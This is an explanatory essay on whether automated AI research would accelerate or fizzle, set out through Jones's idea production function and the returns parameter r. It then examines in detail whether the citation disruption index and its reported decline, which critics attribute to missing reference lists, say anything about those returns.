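# Declining disruption, harder-to-find ideas and the returns to research in models of an AI intelligence explosion

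## What the returns to research are and why models of automated AI research depend on them

The returns to research measure how much technological progress comes from an increase in research effort. Economists developed the concept to explain long-run growth, and forecasters now apply it to the narrower case in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems. Progress might then accelerate, because each improvement adds to the capacity to make more. It might also slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more effort.

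People who expect automated AI research to fizzle out rather than speed up often cite two kinds of evidence. Citation studies report that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive over the decades. Economic studies report that it takes ever more researchers to keep a technology improving at the same rate. Whether either finding helps predict the outcome depends on how it relates to the returns parameter r, which most models of automated AI research contain in some form.

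The accelerating outcome is usually called a software intelligence explosion, a name that came from the research organisation Forethought. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) defines it as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, on a constant stock of computing hardware. "Software" here covers algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Software matters most in the short run because its feedback loop is fast. A developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

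In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), fully automating research is not enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion.

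### The idea production function

The models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, for instance the number of transistors on a chip or the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast that level rises. R is research effort, usually the number of researchers. The constant δ converts effort into progress and sets the overall pace. The two exponents determine the returns to research.

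The first, λ, is the duplication parameter. Doubling the number of researchers at a given moment multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress is twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it is only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

The difficulty parameter, β, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate, g_A:

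g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of the technology level A divides its growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If β is above 0, the growth rate falls over time, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find. When β is between 0 and 1, the absolute increases in A still get larger, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate steady. When β is above 1, the absolute increases shrink too. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, switches between this notation and an equivalent one with φ = 1 − β, so a reader may see the same claim with the sign reversed.

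Jones added β for an empirical reason. Several growth models of the early 1990s in effect set it to 0, which implies that the growth rate should rise whenever the number of researchers rises. In the abstract of his 1995 article, on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones calls that prediction inconsistent with data from industrialised economies. The number of researchers had multiplied, but growth had not sped up. A positive β reconciles these facts because it implies that the extra researchers were needed just to keep the growth rate constant.

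### Reading r off a period of steady growth

Suppose that research effort and technology have both grown at constant percentage rates for a long time. Then g_A, the left-hand side of the last equation, is constant, and the right-hand side has to be constant too. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so R^λ grows at λ·g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and A^(−β) shrinks at β·g_A. The two have to cancel:

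β·g_A = λ·g_R

Rearranging gives the returns parameter:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If a technology improves by 6% a year while the research effort on it grows by 4% a year, r is 1.5. If it improves by only 2% a year with the same growth in effort, r is 0.5.

Forecasters tend to read r in a second way, as the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this reading by integrating Jones's equation. A^β rises in proportion to the research done so far, adjusted for duplication. With no duplication (λ = 1), doubling cumulative research doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times. With duplication, the reading still holds along a path of steady growth.

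The formula is convenient because estimating the ratio takes only two growth rates, whereas separating λ from β takes good data on how progress responds to changes in effort. However, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the "naive" approach in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, and recommend it for rough estimates.

One weakness is the assumption of steady growth. Jones calculates how long an economy takes to return halfway to its steady growth rate after a disturbance. If the steady rate is 1% a year and growth starts at 2%, this takes 14 years when β is 3 and 203 years when β is 0.2. Faster-growing technologies settle sooner, but a low β still means a slow return. A ratio of growth rates over a few decades is therefore least reliable where ideas are getting harder to find only slowly. For example, if research effort has recently begun to grow faster, technology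 will not yet have caught up, and the ratio will be below the true r.

### What changes when AI does the research

In Jones's model, research effort R grows for reasons outside the equation, ultimately because the population grows. When research is automated, R depends on A, which now stands for software efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a fixed amount of computing delivers. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, doubling A lets the same machines run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A.

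Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate the contest between a growing AI workforce and ideas that get harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Progress speeds up only when the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two per doubling, because the workforce grows by a factor of two each time.

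In Jones's equation the same argument takes one substitution. Putting R = kA, with k a constant, into the growth-rate form gives

g_A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c collects the constants. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. It slows down if r is below 1. At exactly 1 the two forces cancel and growth stays exponential. As Chan and colleagues work out, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

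Cunningham and colleagues reach the threshold by adding up the elasticities of feedback loops, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. With human researchers only, a 1% rise in A changes the speed of progress by (1 − β)%, which is below 1% whenever ideas get harder to find. AI researchers add a second loop from A to the speed of progress, with an elasticity of λ in the simple model here. Progress accelerates if the two elasticities sum to more than 1, which again requires λ to exceed β.

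The table shows the doublings at three values of r. It assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that there is no duplication, so λ is 1 and β is 1/r.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty parameter β | 1.43 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
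| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Third doubling | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fourth doubling | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 4.4 years | 300 days | 131 days |

At r = 0.7, each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the last. This is technically a fizzle, but software still improves thirty-two-fold in just under ten months. Forethought makes the same observation and very roughly compares the first year's gain with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time, including gains from hardware. An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but there can still be a burst of fast progress when research is automated, because the research workforce suddenly becomes much larger.

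At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. The intervals shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and under the equation software efficiency becomes infinite at around day 145. The philosopher Toby Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats such an equation as a description that may fit well over some range but must fail before the infinite point. Physical limits would eventually push r down, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before reaching them.

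Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether capabilities must reach infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only when they do, and call the weaker condition, a growth rate that rises with the level of technology, "self-sustaining acceleration". Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate, which in his model always leads to infinity in finite time because the exponents are constant. Ord gives a counterexample to the general claim, dA/dt = A·log A, in which A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

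The value of r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. How sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.33, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, compared with 79% in the example without duplication. So two forecasters can agree on r and still disagree about how abrupt an explosion would be.

Ord uses r differently, for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but his values above and below it differ from the ones here, so the right-hand column of the table would have an r of 1.33 in his paper.

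The threshold holds only if research effort rises in proportion to A and nothing else is in short supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, derives the same condition in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* but warns that research also needs experiments. If better software does not greatly reduce the computing power that experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion. The standard models also make the strong assumption that λ is constant, so that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because people can divide the work only so far. Holding hardware fixed, on the other hand, makes the threshold harder to meet. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues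 (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add feedback from other fields of research and from rising output that pays for more research. This feedback can help to overcome diminishing returns that software alone could not.

### "Harder to find" is compatible with both outcomes

Ideas get harder to find when β is above 0, as it is in all three columns of the table. Even in the explosive column, each doubling takes about 60% more research than the one before. A fizzle requires β to be above λ, which is a much stronger condition.

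The two are easy to confuse because they are equivalent when the number of researchers is constant. Any positive β then slows growth, and the pessimistic reading of "harder to find" is correct. Once progress increases the number of researchers, whether growth slows depends on whether that number or the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster.

Estimates for existing technologies show that ideas can get harder to find whether r is above or below 1. Jones puts β at roughly 0.2 for the density of computer chips and roughly 3 for total factor productivity in the United States, which is the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Both figures assume that λ is 1, so the implied r is about 5 for chips and about one third for the economy as a whole. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases. By the end of the period Jones considers, doubling chip density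 took eighteen times the research effort it took in the early 1970s. The threshold at 1 applies only where the technology does its own research, and chip progress did not explode at an r of 5 because denser chips do not supply chip designers in proportion to their density.

So even solid evidence that β is positive rules out only the case in which progress never gets harder and any feedback from AI to research would be explosive. A forecast also requires knowing how large β is relative to λ for AI software.

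### Calibration and the two bodies of evidence

These numbers come from calibration, which means choosing values for a model's parameters so that its behaviour matches observed data. Forethought, for example, estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers working on it has grown. This assumes that the r measured for human research will still hold once research is automated. The estimate also has to be fairly precise, because progress explodes if r is above 1 and fizzles if it is below. With λ at 1, a β of 0.9 gives an r of 1.11 and a slow explosion, while a β of 1.1 gives an r of 0.91 and a slow fizzle. Epoch AI's central estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1.

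Direct data on AI are so thin that evidence about science and technology in general looks like an attractive substitute. The economic evidence, best known from the 2020 article *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, compares the growth of research effort with the growth of a technology, which are the two rates in the formula for r. The citation evidence uses the disruption index, which scores a paper or patent from −1 to 1 depending on whether later works cite it alone or together with the works in its reference list. The index includes neither research effort nor the level of technology, so anyone who wants to derive a value of r from its decline first has to establish what it measures.

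## How the disruption index is computed and what it captures

The disruption index began as a measure for patents. Researchers had long counted how often later patents cite an invention, but a count does not show whether the invention replaced older technology or made it more useful. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, tried to separate the two by looking at what else the later patents cite. If later patents cite an invention but stop citing the technologies it built on, the invention has probably replaced them. If they cite both, it has probably made the older technologies more valuable. Funk and Owen-Smith called these effects "destabilizing" and "consolidating". In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to scientific papers, and most writers now say "disruptive" instead of "destabilizing".

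### From citations to a score

The calculation starts with a single paper or patent, called the focal work, and its list of references. The next step is to collect every later work that cites the focal work, any of its references, or both, and to count three groups:

- N_F is the number of later works that cite the focal work and none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the focal work and at least one of its references.
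- N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal work.

The score is

(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Each later work counts as +1 if it cites the focal work but none of its references, −1 if it cites both the focal work and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these values.

Suppose that 100 later works cite a paper, its references, or both. Thirty cite only the paper, ten cite both, and sixty cite only the references. The paper's score is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2, which is mildly disruptive. If ten cited only the paper and thirty cited both, the score would be −0.2. The score is 1 only if all the later works cite only the paper, and −1 only if they all cite both.

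Scores change as citations accumulate, so researchers have to fix a period for counting them. CD5 uses the first five years, which Funk and Owen-Smith chose because yearly citations of most patents peak within that time. A longer period can give a very different score. The patent on PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, scored 0.16 after five years and 0.37 by 2010. The score is undefined if nobody cites either the focal work or its references during the period, which happened to 2.8% of the 2.9 million American patents in Funk and Owen-Smith's study.

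### What changes without N_R

The purpose of N_R is to lower the score of a work whose predecessors people still use without it. A common variant leaves this group out:

(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)

Dropping N_R raises the score in the example from 0.2 to 20/40, or 0.5. The variant depends only on how many of the works that cite the focal work also cite its references. The original index also depends on how many other works cite those references. Dropping N_R can change the size of the score enormously but never its sign, because N_R appears only in the denominator.

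One reason for dropping N_R is that a large N_R pulls every score towards zero. This lowers the score of a disruptive work, as intended, but raises the score of a consolidating work, which then looks less consolidating because its predecessors are still popular. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, a review of research on the index, trace this criticism to a proof by Wu and Wu. The table uses their figures, with the worked example in the last row.

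| N_F | N_B | N_R | Original index | Without N_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In practice, N_R is often much larger than N_F + N_B. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) rewrites the index as the variant without N_R, divided by 1 + N_R/(N_F + N_B). In the example, this is 0.5/2.5, which again gives 0.2. The divisor is usually far larger than 2.5. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. The large divisor makes most scores very close to zero, and Lin and colleagues put the median at about −0.0001.

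Another variant, DI5, keeps N_R but counts a later work as citing "both" only if it cites the focal work and at least five of the focal work's references, where the original index requires only one. This reduces the effect of a few famous references that nearly everyone in a field cites out of habit, although the threshold of five is arbitrary. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, lists dozens more indicators.

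### Agreement with expert judgement

The usual example in favour of the index is James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. Their double helix replaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's three-stranded model, which later biologists had little reason to cite. Watson and Crick's paper has a CD5 of 0.62. Lin and colleagues get 0.96 from a different citation database, so the score depends on the data, but the paper is highly disruptive in both.

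Funk and Owen-Smith's patent cases also mostly match what historians of technology would expect. A Columbia University patent on inserting foreign genes into cells, one of the foundations of biotechnology, scored 0.70 after five years. A Monsanto patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's weedkiller scored −0.85. By 2010 it had 150 citations, and every patent that cited it also cited the technologies it built on.

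Broader support comes from a 2019 survey by Wu and colleagues, which asked scientists in several countries to name papers in their fields that had disrupted earlier work and papers that had extended it. Twenty scholars gave 190 responses. The papers they named as disruptive had an average score of 0.21, in the top 1% of all papers, while those they named as consolidating averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. Lin and colleagues summarise the agreement with an AUC of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen paper from the disruptive list has an 83% chance of scoring higher than one from the consolidating list, compared with 50% for guessing. The panel was small, and the organisers had given it definitions and sample papers, but the result would be hard to explain if the index were only noise.

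Tests against prizes are much less consistent. Wu and colleagues found that 877 Nobel Prize papers had an average score of 0.10, placing them in the top 2%. Later studies covered in Leibel and Bornmann's review used closer comparisons. Wei and colleagues (2020) matched 557 Nobel papers with other papers from the same journals and found nearly identical averages, 0.236 and 0.239. In a 2023 study of 164 Nobel papers, Wei and colleagues controlled for other characteristics of the papers and found that Nobel papers scored 0.07 higher. Wang and colleagues (2023) compared prize-winning biomedical and physical science papers with others that had about the same number of citations. They found no significant relationship between winning a prize and the original index, and a negative one with DI5. Leibel and Bornmann put more trust in the two 2023 studies, which also disagree with each other, because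 databases cover old papers badly.

Other tests compare disruption scores with the judgments of specialists. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) used tags such as "technical advance" and "confirmation" that expert reviewers had attached to biomedical papers. For each of eight tags, the researchers had predicted whether papers with higher scores would receive it more or less often. According to Leibel and Bornmann's review, the original index matched five of the eight predictions and DI5 matched six. Contrary to the prediction, papers with higher scores on either index received fewer "new finding" tags. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) compared physics papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* had picked as milestones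 with comparable papers. The milestone papers scored about 0.15 higher on the original index and 0.24 higher on DI5.

Leibel and Bornmann find the evidence inconclusive, though DI5 has the most consistent record. They also find that citation counts are strongly associated with milestone and Nobel status. This complicates the case for the index, which Funk and Owen-Smith designed to capture something citation counts miss. Part of the association may be circular, because experts can look up citation counts before they choose.

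The largest recent test is less favourable to the original index. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested how well eight indices picked out, from 10.7 million papers, a few hundred that had won major honours, such as a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or a place among *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. Averaged over five kinds of honour, the original index had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The variant without N_R scored 0.58, DI5 scored 0.81 and citation counts scored 0.95. Adding a disruption index to citation counts hardly improved the result except for the 35 Turing Award papers.

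A newer index by Huang and Xie did better than DI5 in this test, with an AUC of 0.88. It compares the focal paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. But Zhou and colleagues found that it rates review articles as more disruptive, on average, than original research, which makes little sense for articles that summarise existing work. Lin, Yang and Wu object that weighting every reference equally allows many little-known references to outweigh the few that matter.

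The survey and the prize test measure different things, so an AUC of 0.83 in the first is compatible with 0.47 in the second. The scholars in the survey sorted papers they already considered notable into disruptive and consolidating ones. In the prize test, an index has to pick out important papers from millions of ordinary ones. An honoured paper that consolidates its field can have a clearly negative score and rank below many obscure papers that score near zero. Zhou and colleagues themselves call prizes an expedient stand-in for disruption. Together, the results suggest that the original index carries some information about how a prominent paper relates to earlier work, but very little about how important a paper is.

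### Disruption and progress

The index describes how a paper relates to earlier work, which is different from how much the paper advances its field. This distinction is central to any use of the index as evidence about the pace of progress. In 1965 Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published a method for calculating how electrons behave in atoms, molecules and solids. It built on established theorems and made them far more useful, and it contributed to a Nobel Prize. Like Watson and Crick's paper, it received more than a hundred citations within five years. Its CD5 is −0.22, because physicists who used the method went on citing the theory behind it. The score reasonably describes how the paper related to earlier physics, but it would be an absurd measure of how much the paper advanced physics.

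Funk and Owen-Smith write that the index captures "the direction of an invention's effects on existing technologies, not the magnitude". Their example is two microscopes that made nanotechnology possible. The scanning tunnelling microscope scored 1.00. The atomic force microscope, which came five years later and built on it, scored only 0.09, but it could image living organisms and turned out to be more important for the field. Funk and Owen-Smith also proposed a second index that multiplies the score by the number of citations the patent received. On this measure, the PageRank patent scores 5.2 after five years and the Monsanto soybean patent −128. The second index combines the direction of an invention's effects with its use in later patents, but it doesn't directly measure technical improvement.

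A more general argument is that most progress is cumulative. Funk and Owen-Smith cite historical research on petrol refining, where successive improvements to existing processes brought large gains, and they write that consolidating technologies account for "the lion's share" of the economic and social benefits of technological progress. If that is right, we should expect much of the most valuable work to score low. A technology could get 40% better every year through inventions that each refine the one before, but if engineers cited the whole chain, its average disruption score would be negative every year.

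Disruption could still matter, because a field might run out of refinements unless somebody occasionally finds a new approach. A lack of disruptive work today might then slow progress later. But that is a separate claim about how progress happens, and the citation counts don't establish it.

The index can also miss cases where one invention replaces another. The Columbia gene patent eventually displaced chemical methods of finding drugs, but it cited none of them, so their decline had no effect on its score. Funk and Owen-Smith warn that the index may be biased when applied to inventions like this, which solve an old problem with methods from another domain. People often have such inventions in mind when they speak of disruption.

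### The objection from small counts and countries

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the whole approach. They were responding to an article in *Science* by Cui and colleagues, which used the index to argue that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age. Their simplest point is that a paper nobody would call a breakthrough can score highly. Suppose only three later works are relevant to a paper. Two cite it alone, and the third cites it along with one of its references. The paper scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which is above the average for the papers that experts in the 2019 survey named as disruptive.

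They then rank countries by the share of their papers with a positive score, using Cui and colleagues' data. Iraq comes first with 57.5%, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India is 26th with 34.3% and China 66th with 26.9%. The original article contrasted the young scientific workforces of China and India with the older ones of the United States and Britain, but did not discuss the countries at the top. Age cannot explain the gap between Iraq or Nigeria and China, because scientists' average career length is between five and six years in all three.

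Larrègue and Gingras consider three explanations. The first is that Iraqi and Nigerian scientists make breakthroughs at exceptional rates, which they assume Cui and colleagues do not believe either. The second is that the index reflects citing habits that have little to do with a paper's content, especially in small or poorly funded research systems. The ten highest-ranked countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, against 27,196 for the ten lowest, although the correlation between a country's output and its share of disruptive papers is weak, at about −0.2. The third is that authors in countries such as Iraq and Nigeria replace internationally known references with local ones that suit local concerns. Larrègue and Gingras do not claim to know which explanation is right. Incomplete databases could also contribute, since references missing from a database cannot count against a paper.

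The ranking is strong evidence against using the share of positive scores to compare countries. It is weaker evidence against the index in general, because counting positive scores treats 0.001 and 0.9 as the same and gives a paper with three citations as much weight as one with three thousand. Some researchers use stricter rules. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) leaves out papers without references or citations and counts a paper as disruptive only if it is in the top 5% of its field. Leibel and Bornmann report that researchers increasingly require a minimum number of citations and references, such as ten of each. These rules address the problem of rarely cited papers, but they would not help if people in different places or periods cite differently.

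Larrègue and Gingras object more fundamentally that nobody has shown what it means to cite a paper without its references. Authors cite for many reasons, including to persuade readers or to name a familiar idea. A later author may leave out the older work because the new paper made it obsolete or because it explains the older work conveniently. Larrègue and Gingras compare the search for better versions of the index to improving a hygrometer, which measures humidity, in the hope of measuring temperature. Leibel and Bornmann are more sympathetic to the index but agree that "disruption" still lacks a precise definition.

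### The defenders' answer

Lin and colleagues reply with the narrower claim that the index measures relative innovation, which they define as a paper's ability to displace its most-cited reference. They argue that it never measured absolute innovation, although many people, including Wu in earlier work, had understood it that way. The most-cited reference matters most because it receives on average 40% of all citations to a paper's references. On this view, a high score means that a new answer to a question has replaced an old one, as light bulbs replaced candles.

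The evidence for this comes from 49,077 highly cited and highly disruptive papers. In 52% of cases, the paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field, compared with 1.4% if fields were matched at random. But papers mostly cite work in their own field anyway, so a rate far above random is to be expected. Two papers in the same field may also be answering very different questions.

One of their own examples shows that a paper can displace an earlier one in later citations without replacing its result. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers scores 0.71, and its most-cited reference is Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. Turing's paper opened a new line of research whose authors did not need to cite Gödel, but Gödel's theorems are as true and important as they were before.

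The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it fits the survey results and the DNA example. But if it is right, the index loses most of its usefulness as a measure of progress, because how far a paper outshines its predecessor in citations depends on the predecessor as well as the paper. An excellent paper that builds on a very famous one will score near zero, and the same paper would score higher if its main reference were obscure.

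### One work and an average

For a single work with plenty of citations and a complete list of references, a score far from zero shows whether later papers mostly cited the work alone or together with its references. Someone who knows the field can then check whether this reflects a real break with earlier ideas. A score near zero is ambiguous. It can mean that the two kinds of citation balance, or that N_R, the number of later papers citing only the work's references, is very large. For example, if 500 later papers cite a work alone, 100 cite it with its references and 39,400 cite only the references, the score is 0.01, even though five out of six papers that cite the work cite none of its references.

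Averaging the index over many works creates further problems. The average gives every paper the same weight, whatever its influence, and depends on how many ordinary papers people publish. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, of which ten score 0.5 and the rest 0. The average is 0.05. If the field later produces 1,000 papers a year and still has ten that score 0.5, the average falls by 90%, to 0.005, although the yearly number of disruptive papers has not changed. Whether this decline is bad depends on what the other 990 papers contribute, which their scores of 0 do not measure.

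Funk and Owen-Smith had doubts about averaging CD5 from the start. When they averaged it over the patents of each of about a hundred American universities, almost none of the characteristics they tested, such as research funding or ties with industry, helped explain the differences between universities. They concluded that the average might not be the best summary of such varied collections of patents. A larger sample is not necessarily better, because averaging over millions of papers cancels random errors in the scores but not errors that grow or shrink steadily over the decades.

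## The reported decline and the dispute over missing references

The best-known claim that science is becoming less disruptive comes from Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They averaged CD5 over tens of millions of papers and patents and found that it had fallen by roughly 80% to 100% in every broad field. In August 2026 *Nature*, which had published the article, published a critique by researchers in Belgium and a reply from the original authors. The critics trace most of the fall to database records with missing reference lists. Such records became rarer over the decades, so averaging over millions of works does not cancel the error.

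### The size of the fall

The main analysis covers 25 million papers (1945 to 2010) from the commercial database Web of Science and 3.9 million American patents (1976 to 2010). Park and colleagues repeated it on 20 million papers in four other databases, for a total of 45 million papers. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

| Field | Average CD5 at the start | Average CD5 in 2010 | Fall |
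|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

A caption in the same article gives larger falls for the two patent fields, 93.5% and 96.4%, but these do not match the averages in the text. Most of the decline came early. The patent averages began to level off between 2000 and 2005. After about 1980, the averages for papers fell only slowly in the life sciences and physical sciences but kept falling faster in the social sciences and technology.

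The number of highly disruptive works hardly changed, even though the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. Park and colleagues divided the works with positive scores into four bands of equal width and counted the works in each band each year. The yearly count stayed almost flat in the three bands above 0.25. They use this finding to explain how the average could fall despite recent achievements such as the detection of gravitational waves and the COVID-19 vaccines. The pattern resembles the earlier example of a field that produces ten disruptive papers a year while its total output grows tenfold.

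Park and colleagues doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries caused the decline. They argue that different fields were unlikely to run out of them at similar times and rates, yet the curves for all fields look much the same. However, a change in record-keeping that affected every field would also make the curves look alike.

Park and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower part of existing knowledge. Over time, papers and patents cited a less varied set of earlier works, and a larger share of their citations went to the most-cited 1%. Authors also cited older works and cited themselves more often. In regressions that control for field and year, less varied references, more self-citation and older references are all associated with lower disruption scores. These correlations do not show that narrow reading causes less disruptive work. Park and colleagues nevertheless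 recommend giving researchers more time to read widely, and conclude that science does not appear to have reached the end of the "endless frontier". On their interpretation, the decline is not evidence that few discoveries remain.

They also tried to rule out other explanations. The average fell even among Nobel-winning papers and papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which suggests that a growing number of poor papers was not responsible. It also fell in all the databases, over longer citation periods, and on two variants of the index, including a version of DI5 that ignores later works that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. The language of titles and abstracts changed in ways that seemed consistent with the decline.

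The most important checks tested whether changes in citing habits explained the decline. Reference lists have grown longer, and the more references a work has, the more likely a later work that cites it is to also cite one of them by chance. Park and colleagues first corrected for this by subtracting the number of references a work makes from N_R, the number of later works that cite its references but not the work itself. They then ran regressions that controlled for the length of reference lists, the number of new works and the size of research teams. Finally, they compared the real scores with scores from randomly rearranged citation networks. The decline persisted in all three checks.

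### Why a missing reference list gives a perfect score

The index doesn't work without a reference list. In the formula (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R), N_B and N_R count later works that cite at least one of the focal work's references. If a database lists no references for the focal work, both are 0 and the formula becomes N_F/N_F, which is 1 if at least one later work cites the focal work. If none does, the score is undefined and the work drops out of the average.

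Suppose that 20 later works cite a paper, that 10 of them also cite one of its references, and that another 970 cite its references but not the paper. The paper's score is (10 − 10)/990, or 0, the middle of the scale. If the database loses the reference list, the score becomes 20/20, or 1, the most disruptive possible, although neither the paper nor anybody's use of it has changed. A paper with a single citation would also jump to 1.

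The effect on an average depends on how common such records are. If a share p of the works in a given year have no recorded references, and the others have an average score of m, the average for the year is

p + (1 − p) · m

If m stays at 0, a fall in p from 40% to 4% lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.04. This apparent 90% decline in disruption comes entirely from improvements in the database.

### The critique

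Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this is mostly what happened. Their figures here come from that preprint, an earlier version of the critique in *Nature*.

They began by pointing out a bug in the software that Park and colleagues had used to plot histograms of CD5. The bug dropped the highest values, so the histograms omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. The averages included these works, so the bug did not affect the reported decline. But it hid a tall spike at the end of the scale that might have led a reader to ask why so many works had the maximum score.

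The spike contains only 4.3% of the papers, but it dominates the average because most other scores are so close to zero. These papers add 0.043 to the average for the whole period. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the preprint of Park, Leahey and Funk's (2025) reply, reports an average of 0.040, so the other 96% of papers must average slightly below zero. The spike matters less for patents, where it adds 0.049 to an average of 0.123 and the rest still have a clearly positive average.

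When Holst and colleagues removed every work with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. This test is imprecise because a work with a complete reference list can also score 1. Of the patents with that score, 78% had no recorded references and 22% had some. Park and colleagues object that removing both groups flattens the trend more than the critics' argument can justify.

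Holst and colleagues could not identify the papers with no recorded references in the Web of Science data available to them, so they analysed about 40 million papers in SciSciNet, a free database. Of the papers with a disruption score of 1, 97% had no recorded references. The share of such papers fell over time along a curve much like the reported decline in disruption, and the decline disappeared when only these papers were removed. The same happened with 1.7 million computer science papers from another database.

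Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They had to draw 238 papers to find 100 whose text they could open. They found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. Of the seven papers that did not, four belonged to lists of abstracts. The patents came from the data that Park and colleagues had used, but the papers came from SciSciNet, so the 93% figure is good evidence about SciSciNet but only indirect evidence about Web of Science.

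The original checks missed the problem. Subtracting the number of references from N_R has no effect when both are 0, so the corrected score is still 1. The version of DI5 used in these checks also gives a score of 1 to a cited work with no references. The regression controlled for the number of references, but it assumed that each additional reference changes the score by the same amount. The score actually drops sharply between zero references and one, and changes much less after that.

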